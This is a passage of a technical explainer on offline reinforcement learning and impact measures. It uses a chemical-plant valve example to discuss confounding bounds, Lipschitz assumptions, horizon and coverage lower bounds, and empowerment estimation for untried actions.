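On the high-pressure shifts, the operators opened the valve to 20% nine times out of ten. If $\Gamma=2$, the mean loss a setting would have caused on the shifts when they rejected it is between half and twice its recorded mean. The closed valve has a recorded mean of 29, so it would have averaged at least 14.5 on the other nine-tenths of shifts. Its overall mean is therefore at least $0.1\times29+0.9\times14.5\approx16$. The 20% setting has a recorded mean of 5 and would have averaged at most 10 on the remaining tenth, so its overall mean is at most 5.5. Opening the valve to 20% is still clearly better. By this rough calculation, $\Gamma$ would have to exceed 5.8 to put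 that conclusion in doubt.

For larger problems, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, derive *sharp* bounds, meaning that no narrower range is correct under the same assumptions. An earlier method by Kallus and Zhou searched numerically for the worst hidden confounder, using importance weights that could make the search unstable. Hess and colleagues prove that the search is unnecessary. The analyst can work out the worst mean outcome $Q^+(a,x)$ for each action and context, and then average over the policy:

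$$V^+(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,Q^+(a,X)\Big]$$

An agent can then directly choose the policy with the lowest worst-case loss. But the method requires overlap, and the log has no recorded mean for full opening that could be doubled or halved.

### When the demonstrator could see the danger

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to actions that lead from one state to another. In its example, an expert walks to a goal through a windy corridor beside lava. The expert can feel the wind and moves forward only when doing so is safe. A learner that can't observe the wind finds that moving forward almost always leads to the goal, and concludes that the corridor is safe.

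To correct this, Huang and colleagues define a *counterfactual transition* $\mathcal T(s,a,a',s')$. This is the probability that action $a$ would have led from state $s$ to state $s'$, given that the expert actually chose $a'$. When $a=a'$, the records supply the answer. When the two differ, the records are silent, because the expert may have avoided $a$ for a good reason. The true effect of taking $a$ averages over everything the expert might have chosen:

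$$P_a(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\mathcal T(s,a,a',s')\,P(a'\mid s)$$

With a limited list of possible actions, the worst case is that the next state follows the records with probability $P(a\mid s)$ and is otherwise as bad as possible. If the expert moved forward on 70% of steps at some point in the corridor, the learner should allow for a 30% chance that moving forward there ends in the lava. For an action the expert never took, $P(a\mid s)$ is zero and the worst case is certain disaster. Huang and colleagues prove that planning with this worst case never overestimates the chance of reaching the goal.

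When actions vary continuously, an added Lipschitz assumption means that the distribution of next states after $a$ can differ from the one after a recorded action $a'$ by at most $L$ times the distance between $a$ and $a'$. A neural network learns pessimistic transitions within this limit, but it only approximates the worst case, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

They tested the method in three simulated environments where a shortcut was dangerous for anyone who couldn't see the hazard. They compared it with several methods that ignore hidden confounders, including standard contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns to distinguish states that follow an action from unrelated states.

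| Environment | Success with worst-case transitions | Success with standard contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 92% | 51% |
| Maze with hidden swamps | 100% | 35% |
| Four-legged robot with falling rocks | 82% | 63% |

In the corridor, the pessimistic agent always took the safe route, although that route needed about 39 steps instead of 13. In the swamp maze, the standard agent always took the shortcut. Each of three swamps was inactive 70% of the time, so the agent succeeded about as often as chance would predict ($0.7^3\approx0.34$).

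The agent had data that a valve agent would lack. Some demonstrations already followed the safe route, and a separate set of failures gave the agent examples of disaster, such as standing in the lava. In the rockfall task, the researchers also forced crossings when the expert would have waited, so that the transition model's training data included collisions. They could collect data on the dangerous action by taking it because doing so in a simulation does little harm.

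### Choosing L where there are no data

The main objection to Lipschitz bounds is that $L$ has to hold where there are no data. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the data give only a minimum for $L$, the steepest slope among the recorded cases, and that the outcome may be much less smooth elsewhere. Koo and colleagues start from the slopes in their data, and say that whether a given $L$ is large enough is "generally unverifiable".

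The recorded slopes are an especially poor guide to $L$ when operators are careful. Operators who stay well below the opening at which the loss begins to climb record only the gentle part of the curve, so the better they are at avoiding the danger, the smaller $L$ appears from their log.

In the earlier AUP example, the agent opened the valve because it extrapolated its three auxiliary values in a straight line. Lipschitz bounds with the smallest slopes consistent with the log would not have stopped it, because the lowest values in their ranges are those straight-line estimates. To include the true values, the bounds would need slopes about 22, 22 and 75 times as steep as the recorded ones.

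Khan and colleagues suggest deciding what a policy has to achieve and then asking how smooth the outcome must be to guarantee it, rather than choosing one value of $L$ in advance. In the Yahoo data, for instance, one policy was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% if $L$ was at most 0.5. Ma and colleagues likewise call committing to one level of smoothness "fundamentally untenable". They raise $L$ until the conclusion fails and compare that value with the slopes where data exist.

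This is a sensible way to report the uncertainty, but it can make an action look safer than it is. Suppose the plant can accept a mean loss of up to 50 from full opening. With the means of 2 and 4, the upper limit stays below 50 until $L$ reaches $(50-4)/80=0.575$. An analyst could correctly report that the mean loss is acceptable unless the loss climbs more than five times as steeply as anywhere in the log. That margin seems wide, but full opening is still unsafe because the pipe bursts at 60%.

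The assumption concerns average outcomes, so it can hold for some finite $L$ even when each pipe bursts at a threshold. If the pipes' thresholds are spread evenly from 50% to 70% opening, the mean loss rises steadily over those 20 points instead of jumping. But it rises by about 4 points of loss per point of opening, roughly 40 times the recorded slope. An $L$ that large again makes the range for full opening cover the whole scale.

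Irreversible changes are even harder to bound. One valve opening may burst a pipe and force the plant to shut down, while a nearly identical one almost bursts it and lets the plant carry on. The difference in loss is 82 points if the loss covers only the current shift, but it can be up to 30 times as large if the loss covers the next 30 shifts and the pipe stays broken. The longer the period an agent considers, the worse a smoothness assumption fits an action it can't undo.

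The best argument for bounds is that they make the assumption explicit. A straight line through the two recorded means predicts a loss of 12 from full opening, but a reader may not realize that this depends on the slope staying the same for another 80 points. If the prediction is instead a range of 0 to 12 with "$L=0.1$" beside it, an engineer can see the assumption and might use the pipe's pressure rating to check whether the loss could rise by more than 0.1 per point anywhere between 20% and 100%. Without that kind of knowledge, there is no good reason to prefer an $L$ of 0.1 to an $L$ of 2, and the range for full opening goes back to 0 to 100.

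## Why long chains of consequences are harder

So far, each shift has consisted of one decision followed by one loss. But if the catch tank overflows, most of the harm comes later, as the chemicals run into the drains, the crew chooses what to shut down, and the plant stays closed for repairs. To foresee this harm, an agent has to predict a sequence of states, each of which depends on the one before.

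### Weights that multiply

An analyst can apply importance weighting to a whole sequence by multiplying the weights of its decisions:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $H$ is the *horizon*, the number of steps. Suppose the operators make 20 decisions per shift, tossing a coin each time to choose between closing the valve and opening it to 20%. The target policy always chooses 20%. Each decision that matches the target policy has a weight of $1/0.5=2$, so a shift in which all 20 decisions match has a weight of $2^{20}$, or about one million. A shift with even one mismatch has a weight of zero. Only about one shift in a million matches throughout, so a log of 1,000 shifts has about a 99.9% chance of containing none, in which case the estimated loss is zero. Overlap still holds easily at every step, because the operators choose 20% half the time.

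The problem is much smaller when the two policies are similar. If the operators chose the 20% setting nine times out of ten, the policies would agree throughout 12% of shifts, and each of those shifts would have a weight of about 8.

Weighting whole sequences is also wasteful. It treats two shifts as different because of a choice in the first hour, even if the plant was in the same condition by the third. *Marginalized* importance weights compare only how often the target policy and the data reach a given state and action at step $h$:

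$$\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{D}(s,a)}$$

Suppose the pressure depends only on the previous valve setting, and is high 60% of the time after the valve was closed and 20% of the time after it was 20% open. From the second step onward, the valve is 20% open and the pressure is normal 80% of the time under the target policy and 30% of the time in the log, so the weight is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. When the valve is 20% open and the pressure is high, the weight is 1. The largest weight is therefore about 2.67, however long the shift lasts.

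Li and Jiang (2026) caution in *Q-MMR* that learning these ratios takes strong assumptions. The improvement also depends on the effects of past actions on the plant fading over time, but a burst pipe stays burst until someone repairs it. If the target policy bursts the pipe and the operators never did, the ratio has a zero in its denominator at every later step until the repair.

### How one-step errors compound

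The agent could instead learn a model of a single step and apply it repeatedly. Let $f$ be the true rule that turns one state into the next, and $\hat f$ the learned one. Suppose $\hat f$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, and $f$ multiplies the difference between two states by at most $K$. If $e_t$ is the error after $t$ steps, then

$$e_{t+1}\le\underbrace{|\hat f(\hat x_t)-f(\hat x_t)|}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{|f(\hat x_t)-f(x_t)|}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}\le\varepsilon+K e_t$$

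Starting from a known state, this gives $e_H\le\varepsilon(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{H-1})$. For a model that predicts pressure one minute ahead to within 0.1 bar, the possible error after 20 minutes depends heavily on $K$:

| $K$ | Largest error after 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 bar |
| 1 | 2 bar |
| 1.2 | 18.7 bar |

A vessel that settles after a disturbance has a $K$ below 1. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction that produces it, and $K$ is above 1. These are upper limits on the error, and in practice some errors will cancel. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the model is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, because after full opening the model has to predict from states that don't appear in any log, using its own earlier predictions as input.

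A Q-function has a similar problem. Agents usually learn it by *bootstrapping*, which means fitting each value to the immediate reward plus the agent's own estimate for the next state. If every fit is within $\varepsilon$, the largest error $E$ satisfies $E\le\varepsilon+\gamma E$, and therefore

$$E\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With the discount factor of 0.996 from the AUP gridworlds, an error of 1 in each fit can grow to an error of as much as 250. Even this limit holds only if the fit is good for every state and action, including those with no data.

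### Coverage

For a single decision, overlap was enough to make an estimate possible. For a sequence, the data also have to represent the states that the policy would go on to visit. The usual measure of this is the *concentrability coefficient*:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often the policy reaches a state and action, and $\mu$ is how often that pair occurs in the data. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues explain why $C$ matters in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the reward in the state with the largest ratio could be either +1 or −1, the agent can find out which only from a record of that state, and collecting the first such record takes at least $C$ samples on average.

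Some methods need data that covers every policy, while others need data that covers only the best one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the coefficient for the best policy is finite, an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of samples proportional to that coefficient, the number of states and the square of the horizon. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. The coefficient is infinite for any policy that fully opens the valve.

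In a large plant, no log will contain every state, so the agent has to generalize. A common approach is to describe each state and action by $d$ numbers, called *features*, and to write the Q-function as a weighted sum of them. The data then need to cover the features. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) pictures each record as a dot on a plane. Dots scattered in all directions determine the weights, but dots along a line leave one direction unknown. When there is only one step, ordinary regression will find the weights if the Q-function really is a weighted sum of the features and the dots are well scattered.

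### A correct formula can still fail

The same two conditions are not enough over many steps. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's Q-function is exactly a weighted sum of the features and that the recorded features are spread as evenly as possible. They prove that any method still needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of steps, to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

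Their proof constructs two environments. Write $m$ for $d/2$. At each step there are $m$ ordinary states, which the data cover evenly, and one special state, which the data never include. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the next special state and the other leads to an ordinary one. The special state's features are the sum of $m$ ordinary feature vectors divided by $\sqrt m$. If each of those is worth $v$, the formula makes the special state worth

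$$\frac{m\,v}{\sqrt m}=\sqrt m\,v$$

An ordinary state one step earlier can lead to that special state, so it is worth $\sqrt m\,v$ too. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each step back from the end.

The only informative rewards in the data come at the last step, where each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1. In one environment these rewards average exactly zero, and a policy starting from the first special state has a value of 0. In the other they average $m^{-H/2}$, and the same policy has a value of 1. With eight features and 20 steps, the chance of a +1 is 50% in the first environment and 50.00005% in the second. Telling the two environments apart takes on the order of a trillion samples.

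The special states resemble the plant after full opening because the agent has no record of them and must extrapolate. In this case the extrapolation formula is exactly right and the usual least-squares method gives the correct answer on average, but the method still fails because each step backwards multiplies the noise. So even an engineer who knew the right formula for full opening could get a useless forecast over a long horizon.

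Discounting the future doesn't remove the problem. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) shows that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, $d$, once $d\gamma^2$ exceeds 1, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a version of the paper's example with slightly less evenly spread features, even infinite data are not enough.

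### When the data cover everything reachable

These logs lack the special states, but better coverage does not always remove the difficulty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) gives a construction with much better coverage, in which the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy and the agent knows that the correct Q-function is one of two candidates. The paper proves that any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

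The agent makes one choice. Action 1 has a known value of 3/8, leaving discounting aside. Action 2 leads to one of a large number of intermediate states, and from there to an ending. Some of the intermediate states, the "planted" ones, lead to ending X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays nothing. The others lead to Z or Y, and action 2 never reaches them, but the log includes them anyway. The log doesn't show which states are planted or what Z pays. It could come from either of two environments:

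| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that another state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recorded steps from intermediate states that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded steps from intermediate states that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

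Action 2 is worse than action 1 in the first environment and better in the second, but the recorded endings have the same frequencies in both. The Q-function doesn't help identify the planted states either, because the reward at Z makes all the intermediate states equally valuable.

Seeing the same state twice would help the agent. A state that has once led to X must be planted, so it leads there again a quarter of the time in the first environment and half the time in the second. The log also contains some of the states that action 2 leads to, but the agent has to find one of those states again to learn what happens next. Such repeats are rare when there are many states.

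The cube root of the number of states can be large. For a million states it is only 100, but ten gauges with 100 possible readings each give $10^{20}$ states, whose cube root is about 4.6 million. If the readings vary continuously, the cube root has no upper limit.

In this example, the log includes people taking action 2, but the agent still can't judge the action because its value depends on what happens two steps later. So recording a few full openings of the valve might not be enough for the agent to judge that action either.

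Foster and colleagues call the problem *over-coverage*, meaning that the data mix the states that matter with irrelevant ones that look the same. A real log can't contain states that nobody could reach, so they also prove a version of their result in which policies generate all the data. In that version, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon.

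### Keeping the records in order

These proofs treat the data as separate steps, but a plant's log usually records whole shifts in order. Foster and colleagues left open whether data recorded in order would help, and the answer depends on what else the agent knows.

Jia and colleagues assume only that the candidates include the correct Q-function for the one policy being evaluated. In the worst case, the number of samples the agent needs then grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the data contains complete sequences and the concentrability coefficient grows no faster than the cube of the horizon. If the candidates give two states the same value and neither state recurs in the data, the agent can do no better than pool them. The policy may then visit states in very different proportions in the pooled model than in the real environment.

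*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) has a positive result under a stronger assumption. If the Q-functions of all policies are linear in the features and the data cover all policies, complete sequences are enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, the horizon and the concentrability coefficient, and doesn't depend on the number of states. Plants should therefore preserve the order of the entries in their logs, which takes almost no effort.

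### What makes the problem manageable

Another remedy is to assume more about the candidates. *Bellman completeness* requires that, for any candidate Q-function, the reward plus that function's value at the next state is also a candidate. With this assumption and data that cover all policies, the amount of data needed is manageable. Li and Jiang distinguish two causes of very large weights, missing coverage and a calculation that becomes unstable over many steps. Completeness removes only the instability.

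Completeness is hard to confirm. Che points out that adding functions to the family can break completeness, so a larger neural network may not help. In Foster and colleagues' example, a complete family would need exponentially many functions.

Completeness also helps less when the agent has to find the best policy from data that cover only that policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a case with two first actions. One leads to a region where the log includes the best action, and the other to a region where the good action is one of two that the log never includes. The agent can narrow the Q-function down to four candidates, but it can't easily tell which first action leads where. The number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of states, unless the two first actions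 differ clearly in value. Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. Even with a short list of possible Q-functions, the agent may not be able to identify a policy that is safe under all of them.

A policy is easier to evaluate when it is close to the one that produced the recorded data. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of least squares, the upper bound on the squared error contains a product $C_1C_2\cdots C_H$, where each factor measures how far one step of the policy departs from the recorded features. Over 20 steps, factors of 1.05 multiply to about 2.7, while factors of 2 multiply to about a million. A slightly wider opening might have small factors, but full opening would not.

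Simple dynamics help too. In a *linear MDP*, the probabilities of moving between states are linear in the features. Che lists this as a case where covering one good policy is enough. A plant whose future depends on a few tank levels might be close to a linear MDP as long as no pipe bursts.

Finally, someone may have a good simulator. Foster and colleagues note that if an agent could try policies in their example, the number of trials it needed to learn the best one would not grow with the number of states. By a standard statistical bound, 738 simulated shifts are enough to estimate a mean loss on the 0-to-100 scale to within 5 points with 95% confidence, whether each shift has three steps or 3,000. But this is the loss in the simulator, which can't be checked against the valve log because the log records no full openings.

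| Assumption about the Q-functions | What the data cover | Manageable amount of data in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear for every policy | All features evenly | No (Wang and colleagues) |
| One of two candidates, for every policy | All policies | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| Linear for every policy | All policies, in complete sequences | Yes (Tkachuk and Weisz) |
| Correct for the policy under evaluation | That policy, in complete sequences | No (Jia and colleagues) |
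| Bellman completeness | All policies | Yes (Che) |
| Bellman completeness | The best policy only | No (Liu and colleagues) |

### From the worst case to one plant

A worst-case lower bound means that every method fails on at least one problem that meets the assumptions, but a particular plant may not be such a problem. Wang and colleagues chose features that amplify noise at every step, and Foster and colleagues set the rewards so that two kinds of state have exactly the same value. A tank that fills and drains probably has neither property.

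Researchers have therefore looked for measures of difficulty that apply to a single environment. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) propose one called *feature-dynamics coverage* in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*. They fit the best linear prediction of the next step's features, run it forward under the target policy, and measure how well the data cover the features it produces. Evaluation is tractable even without completeness when the resulting coverage value is small, but the value can also be infinite.

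When the features simply identify each state and action, the measure is the average squared marginalized weight. In the coin-tossing example, ignoring the first step, this is $0.3\times2.67^2+0.2\times1^2\approx2.3$. The same average for whole-sequence weights is about a million, so the long horizon made weighting whole sequences useless even though the underlying problem was easy.

Li and Jiang give an error bound that the agent can calculate from its own data. One part of the bound measures the mismatch between the reweighted data and the target policy, and the other is a statistical error that grows with the size of the weights. The bound holds if the correct Q-function is among the candidates. An agent could use it to detect that it has too little data, but not that its formula is wrong.

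The difference appears in the valve log even with a single step. Suppose the operators chose the setting at random, and the candidates are all straight lines. The line through the recorded means, 2 at 0% and 4 at 20%, gives a predicted loss of 12 at full opening. The mismatch is zero, because a straight line's values at 0% and 20% determine its value at 100%. With 1,000 shifts, the statistical error is about 106 points, more than the whole scale, so the agent has good reason to distrust the prediction. With 100,000 shifts, the error falls to about 11. The agent would then report, with 95% confidence, a loss of at most 23 for an action that bursts the pipe and causes a loss of 90.

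The lower bounds still matter to someone who has to approve such an agent, because they show that forecasts can fail even when the network represents the Q-function well and the log is varied. The designer therefore also needs evidence about the dynamics, such as a reason to think that errors shrink from step to step.

### Many goals after one untried action

AUP's penalty depends on the best policy for each auxiliary reward. The best way to restart production after a spill differs from the best way to clean the ground, so each auxiliary reward needs a separate forecast of a long sequence of actions, starting from a state that no log contains.

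If the data are good, the number of goals adds little to the difficulty. By the standard bound, estimating the values of 30 fixed policies at once takes only about twice as many simulated shifts per policy as estimating one. Coverage is the larger problem. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) notes that evaluating many different policies at once requires *uniform* coverage, in which every action has a positive chance of appearing in the data in every reachable state. This is the strongest assumption the paper lists, and the valve log violates it at the first action.

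Random auxiliary rewards can make long chains of consequences even harder to predict. They worked in the gridworlds, where an agent could learn a separate value for every state and action. In a large plant, the agent needs a formula to estimate these values, and there is little reason to expect a simple formula to fit the Q-function of a random reward.

Searching for the best plan also introduces a bias. Return to the earlier example, in which full opening reduces the three auxiliary values from 10, 8 and 6 to 1, 1 and 0. Suppose that for each goal the agent considers ten equally good recovery plans, and that its estimates are correct on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of ten such estimates is too high by about 4.6 on average. The agent therefore expects values of about 5.6, 5.6 and 4.6, and calculates a penalty of

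$$0.67\times\frac{4.4+2.4+1.4}{24}\approx0.23$$

The true penalty is 0.61, and the task reward for full opening is 0.3. The agent opens the valve because it overestimates how well it could recover, even though its estimate for each plan is unbiased. With more plans to choose from, the bias would be larger.

Designers could shorten the horizon by lowering the discount factor. Lowering it from 0.996 to 0.9 reduces the possible growth of Q-function errors from 250-fold to tenfold, but it also gives later consequences less weight. If the spill takes 60 steps to reach a well, the contamination counts for 79% of its full value at a discount factor of 0.996 and 0.2% at 0.9.

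## Empowerment as a measure of impact, and how it is estimated

AUP and relative reachability need a list of rewards or states to check. *Empowerment* replaces the list with a single number that measures how much control an agent has over its future. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Some safety researchers have proposed keeping the agent's empowerment low, while others have proposed keeping people's empowerment high.

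### Control measured in bits

The definition comes from information theory, where *entropy*, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* between an action $A$ and a later state $S'$ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

Empowerment in state $s$ is the largest mutual information the agent could achieve by varying the probabilities $p(a)$ with which it chooses its actions:

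$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a communication channel. Here the agent's action is the message sent, and the future state is the message received.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, an agent controlling a valve can reach three states if keeping it closed leaves the pressure high, opening it 20% lowers the pressure, and opening it fully empties the vessel.

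| Situation | Distinct results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or 20% open | 2 | 1 bit |
| Closed, 20% open or fully open | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| After a burst that leaves the vessel empty at any setting | 1 | 0 bits |

An estimator that works from the valve log has no data on the third action, so it gives 1 bit instead of 1.58. This error is limited because adding one action to a set with capacity $C$ cannot lower the capacity or raise it above $\log_2(2^C+1)$. It reaches that maximum if no other action can produce the new action's results. With $C=1$, the true value must lie between 1 and 1.58 bits, whatever fully opening the valve does.

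However, that range covers only the control the agent has now. An impact measure also depends on the control the agent would have after full opening, which could be anything from 0 to 1.58 bits. A model fitted to mild actions will probably predict an ordinary state with ordinary control, so it will miss the loss of control, as the AUP penalty did.

### Why actions nobody takes still count

The probabilities that achieve the maximum are hypothetical. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent works out how it *could* affect the world without having to do so. In the valve log, operators left the valve closed on 70% of shifts and set it to 20% open on the rest. If each setting has a distinct result, the operators' choices carry 0.88 bits of information about the result. Opening the valve fully on one shift in 1,000 would raise this to only 0.89 bits, but empowerment would be 1.58 bits however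 rarely they did it.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a starker example, in which an agent has 100 actions and 99 of them have the same result. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, its choice carries about 0.08 bits of information about the result. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the one that differs half the time.

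This is useful for safety, since a rare action can be the dangerous one. But it brings back the overlap problem, because we can estimate the mutual information of the operators' choices from their log, but the maximum depends on actions they avoided.

Empowerment must also be calculated from the probabilities of what follows when someone *sets* the action, rather than when the action is only observed. Salge and colleagues allow estimates from recorded data only if the analyst can rule out a common cause of the action and the outcome, such as high pressure that leads the operators to open the valve.

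### Calculating empowerment from a model

The *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* finds the maximum if we know the probability of every result of every action. It starts with equal probabilities for the actions and measures how far each action's results differ from the average:

$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,P(s'\mid s,b)}$$

It then multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats.

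For example, a valve might have three settings: closed, 20% open and 22% open, where the last two have the same result. Each setting starts with a probability of 1/3. The closed setting's result has an average probability of 1/3, so $d=\log_2 3$ and the algorithm multiplies that setting's probability by 3. The other two settings share a result with an average probability of 2/3, so the algorithm multiplies each of their probabilities by 1.5. After rescaling, the settings' probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every $d$ is now 1, so the algorithm stops at 1 bit, which is correct for two distinct results.

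An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them. If the analyst leaves out full opening, the algorithm will never add it. If the analyst includes it, someone has to supply the probabilities of its results, and the estimate can then be too high or too low.

Jung and colleagues learned those probabilities from experience. They used Gaussian processes, a regression method that gives each prediction an error range, and trained a separate model for each action on that action's own records. The model for an action with no records, such as full opening, can only return the assumption it started with. Since these models predict changes in the state, that assumption would normally be no change on average, with wide uncertainty.

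Longer horizons make empowerment harder to calculate. The usual approach treats each sequence of actions as one large action, and three settings over 20 decisions give about 3.5 billion sequences. To make this manageable, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) samples only some of them. When each sequence has only one possible result, leaving out sequences can only lower the estimate. Missing one setting also causes a larger error over longer horizons. Over 20 decisions, two settings allow at most 20 bits of empowerment, while three allow up to 31.7.

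Empowerment is easier to compute if the system is roughly linear. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the path from actions to sensor readings as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, whose capacity has a standard solution. This needs a model of the dynamics but no record of each action. For the valve, a linear model would predict that opening it fully has five times the effect of opening it 20%. The empowerment estimate would therefore wrongly include fine control over settings above 60%, where the pipe bursts.

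### Estimating it from samples

Other methods avoid listing every action and result. They train a neural network on examples and use it to calculate a lower bound on mutual information. The *Barber–Agakov bound* asks how well a network $q$ can guess the action from its result:

$$I(A;S')\ge H(A)+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big]$$

If an agent chooses between two settings equally often and the network always gives the chosen setting a probability of 0.9, the bound is $1+\log_2 0.9\approx0.85$ bits.

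*Contrastive* methods train a network to pick the true action or result from a set that includes decoys. One common version, InfoNCE, can't give an estimate above $\log_2(N+1)$ bits with $N$ decoys, so seven decoys limit it to 3 bits. The *Donsker–Varadhan bound* removes this ceiling by subtracting the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A few large scores can dominate that average, which makes the estimate unstable.

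These estimates are lower bounds only if the averages are exact. With a finite sample and an imperfect network, an estimate can be too high.

| Method | What it needs | Likely error when an action is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blahut–Arimoto | The probability of every result of every action | Too low if the action is left out; either way if a model guesses its results |
| Linear–Gaussian | A linear model of the dynamics | Either way; too high if the action destroys control |
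| Barber–Agakov | Choices made by the policy being studied, with their results | Too low, unless the labels for the choices come from the results |
| Contrastive | Recorded actions and results, plus decoys | Too low, with a ceiling set by the number of decoys |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Matched and mismatched pairs of actions and results | Too low in principle, but noise can make it far too high |

### Empowerment from a fixed dataset

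*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a way to estimate the maximum from recorded data alone. Earlier estimators check whether an agent's results match its intentions, but a log of somebody else's behavior doesn't record those intentions.

Their method invents the intentions. It defines 50 *skills*, each of which is a policy with a number $z$, and looks for the set of skills whose futures are easiest to tell apart:

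$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_\pi I^\pi(s^+;z\mid s)$$

Here $s^+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. Fifty perfectly distinguishable skills would give $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ bits.

A network learns how often each skill would visit each future state. Let $F_z(x\mid s,a)$ be the chance that the random later state is $x$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. The forecast from one state depends on the forecast from the next state, $s'$:

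$$F_z(x\mid s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[F_z(x\mid s')\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf 1\{x=s\}$$

The last term covers the case where the random later time is the present. Each update needs only one recorded step, so the network can forecast where a skill leads even if nobody in the data followed it from start to finish. The method also adjusts the skills to make their futures more distinct, and penalizes departures from recorded actions. Each of the million training steps updates the forecasts and the skills together.

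Garg and colleagues tested this on OGBench, a collection of simulated goal-reaching tasks. Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these environments, so they checked whether the estimates were high where the agent should have more control. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the estimates peaked at junctions and fell in dead ends. In an open arena with a ball, the estimates peaked near the ball. In a maze with one-way teleporters, they dropped sharply at the entrances, where the next location is random.

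They also adapted four existing estimators to recorded data, and none gave a comparable map:

| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, with decoys from the same batch of data | Reasonable but noisy, with only the coarser trends |
| Contrastive, with decoys from a learned copy of the recorded behavior | Failed |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Virtually unbounded |
| Barber–Agakov, with learned skill labels | At its ceiling almost everywhere |

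Garg and colleagues attribute the failures to approximation errors and *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the data a model learned from and the cases it is applied to. An agent that keeps acting collects new data that correct such errors, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate it, because three of the baselines measure the information in the recorded actions, not the maximum over skills.

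The fourth method assigns skill labels based on where each recorded path started and ended, without using the actions. If the pressure rose on some shifts and fell on others because of the weather, the method could label the two outcomes as two skills and count the weather's effect as the agent's control.

The new method can join steps from different recorded paths into sequences nobody performed. It can also choose new actions, but its forecasts for them are extrapolations, because the network trains on recorded actions with only a little noise added. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. If that scale ran from a closed valve to a fully open one, the noise would shift a 20% opening by about half a percentage point. The future states used in training also come from the dataset, so a network trained on the valve log would have no examples of a burst pipe.

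The weight of the penalty for leaving the data determines how far the method extrapolates. In one soccer dataset, the robot dribbled the ball in nearly every path near it. Estimated empowerment peaked at the ball with a penalty weight of 0.001, but dipped there with a weight of 0.01 because every skill copied the dribbling. Garg and colleagues found that a good weight usually lay within a range of about one order of magnitude, and that on narrow data the penalty had to be weak enough for the policy to "generalize beyond the offline data".

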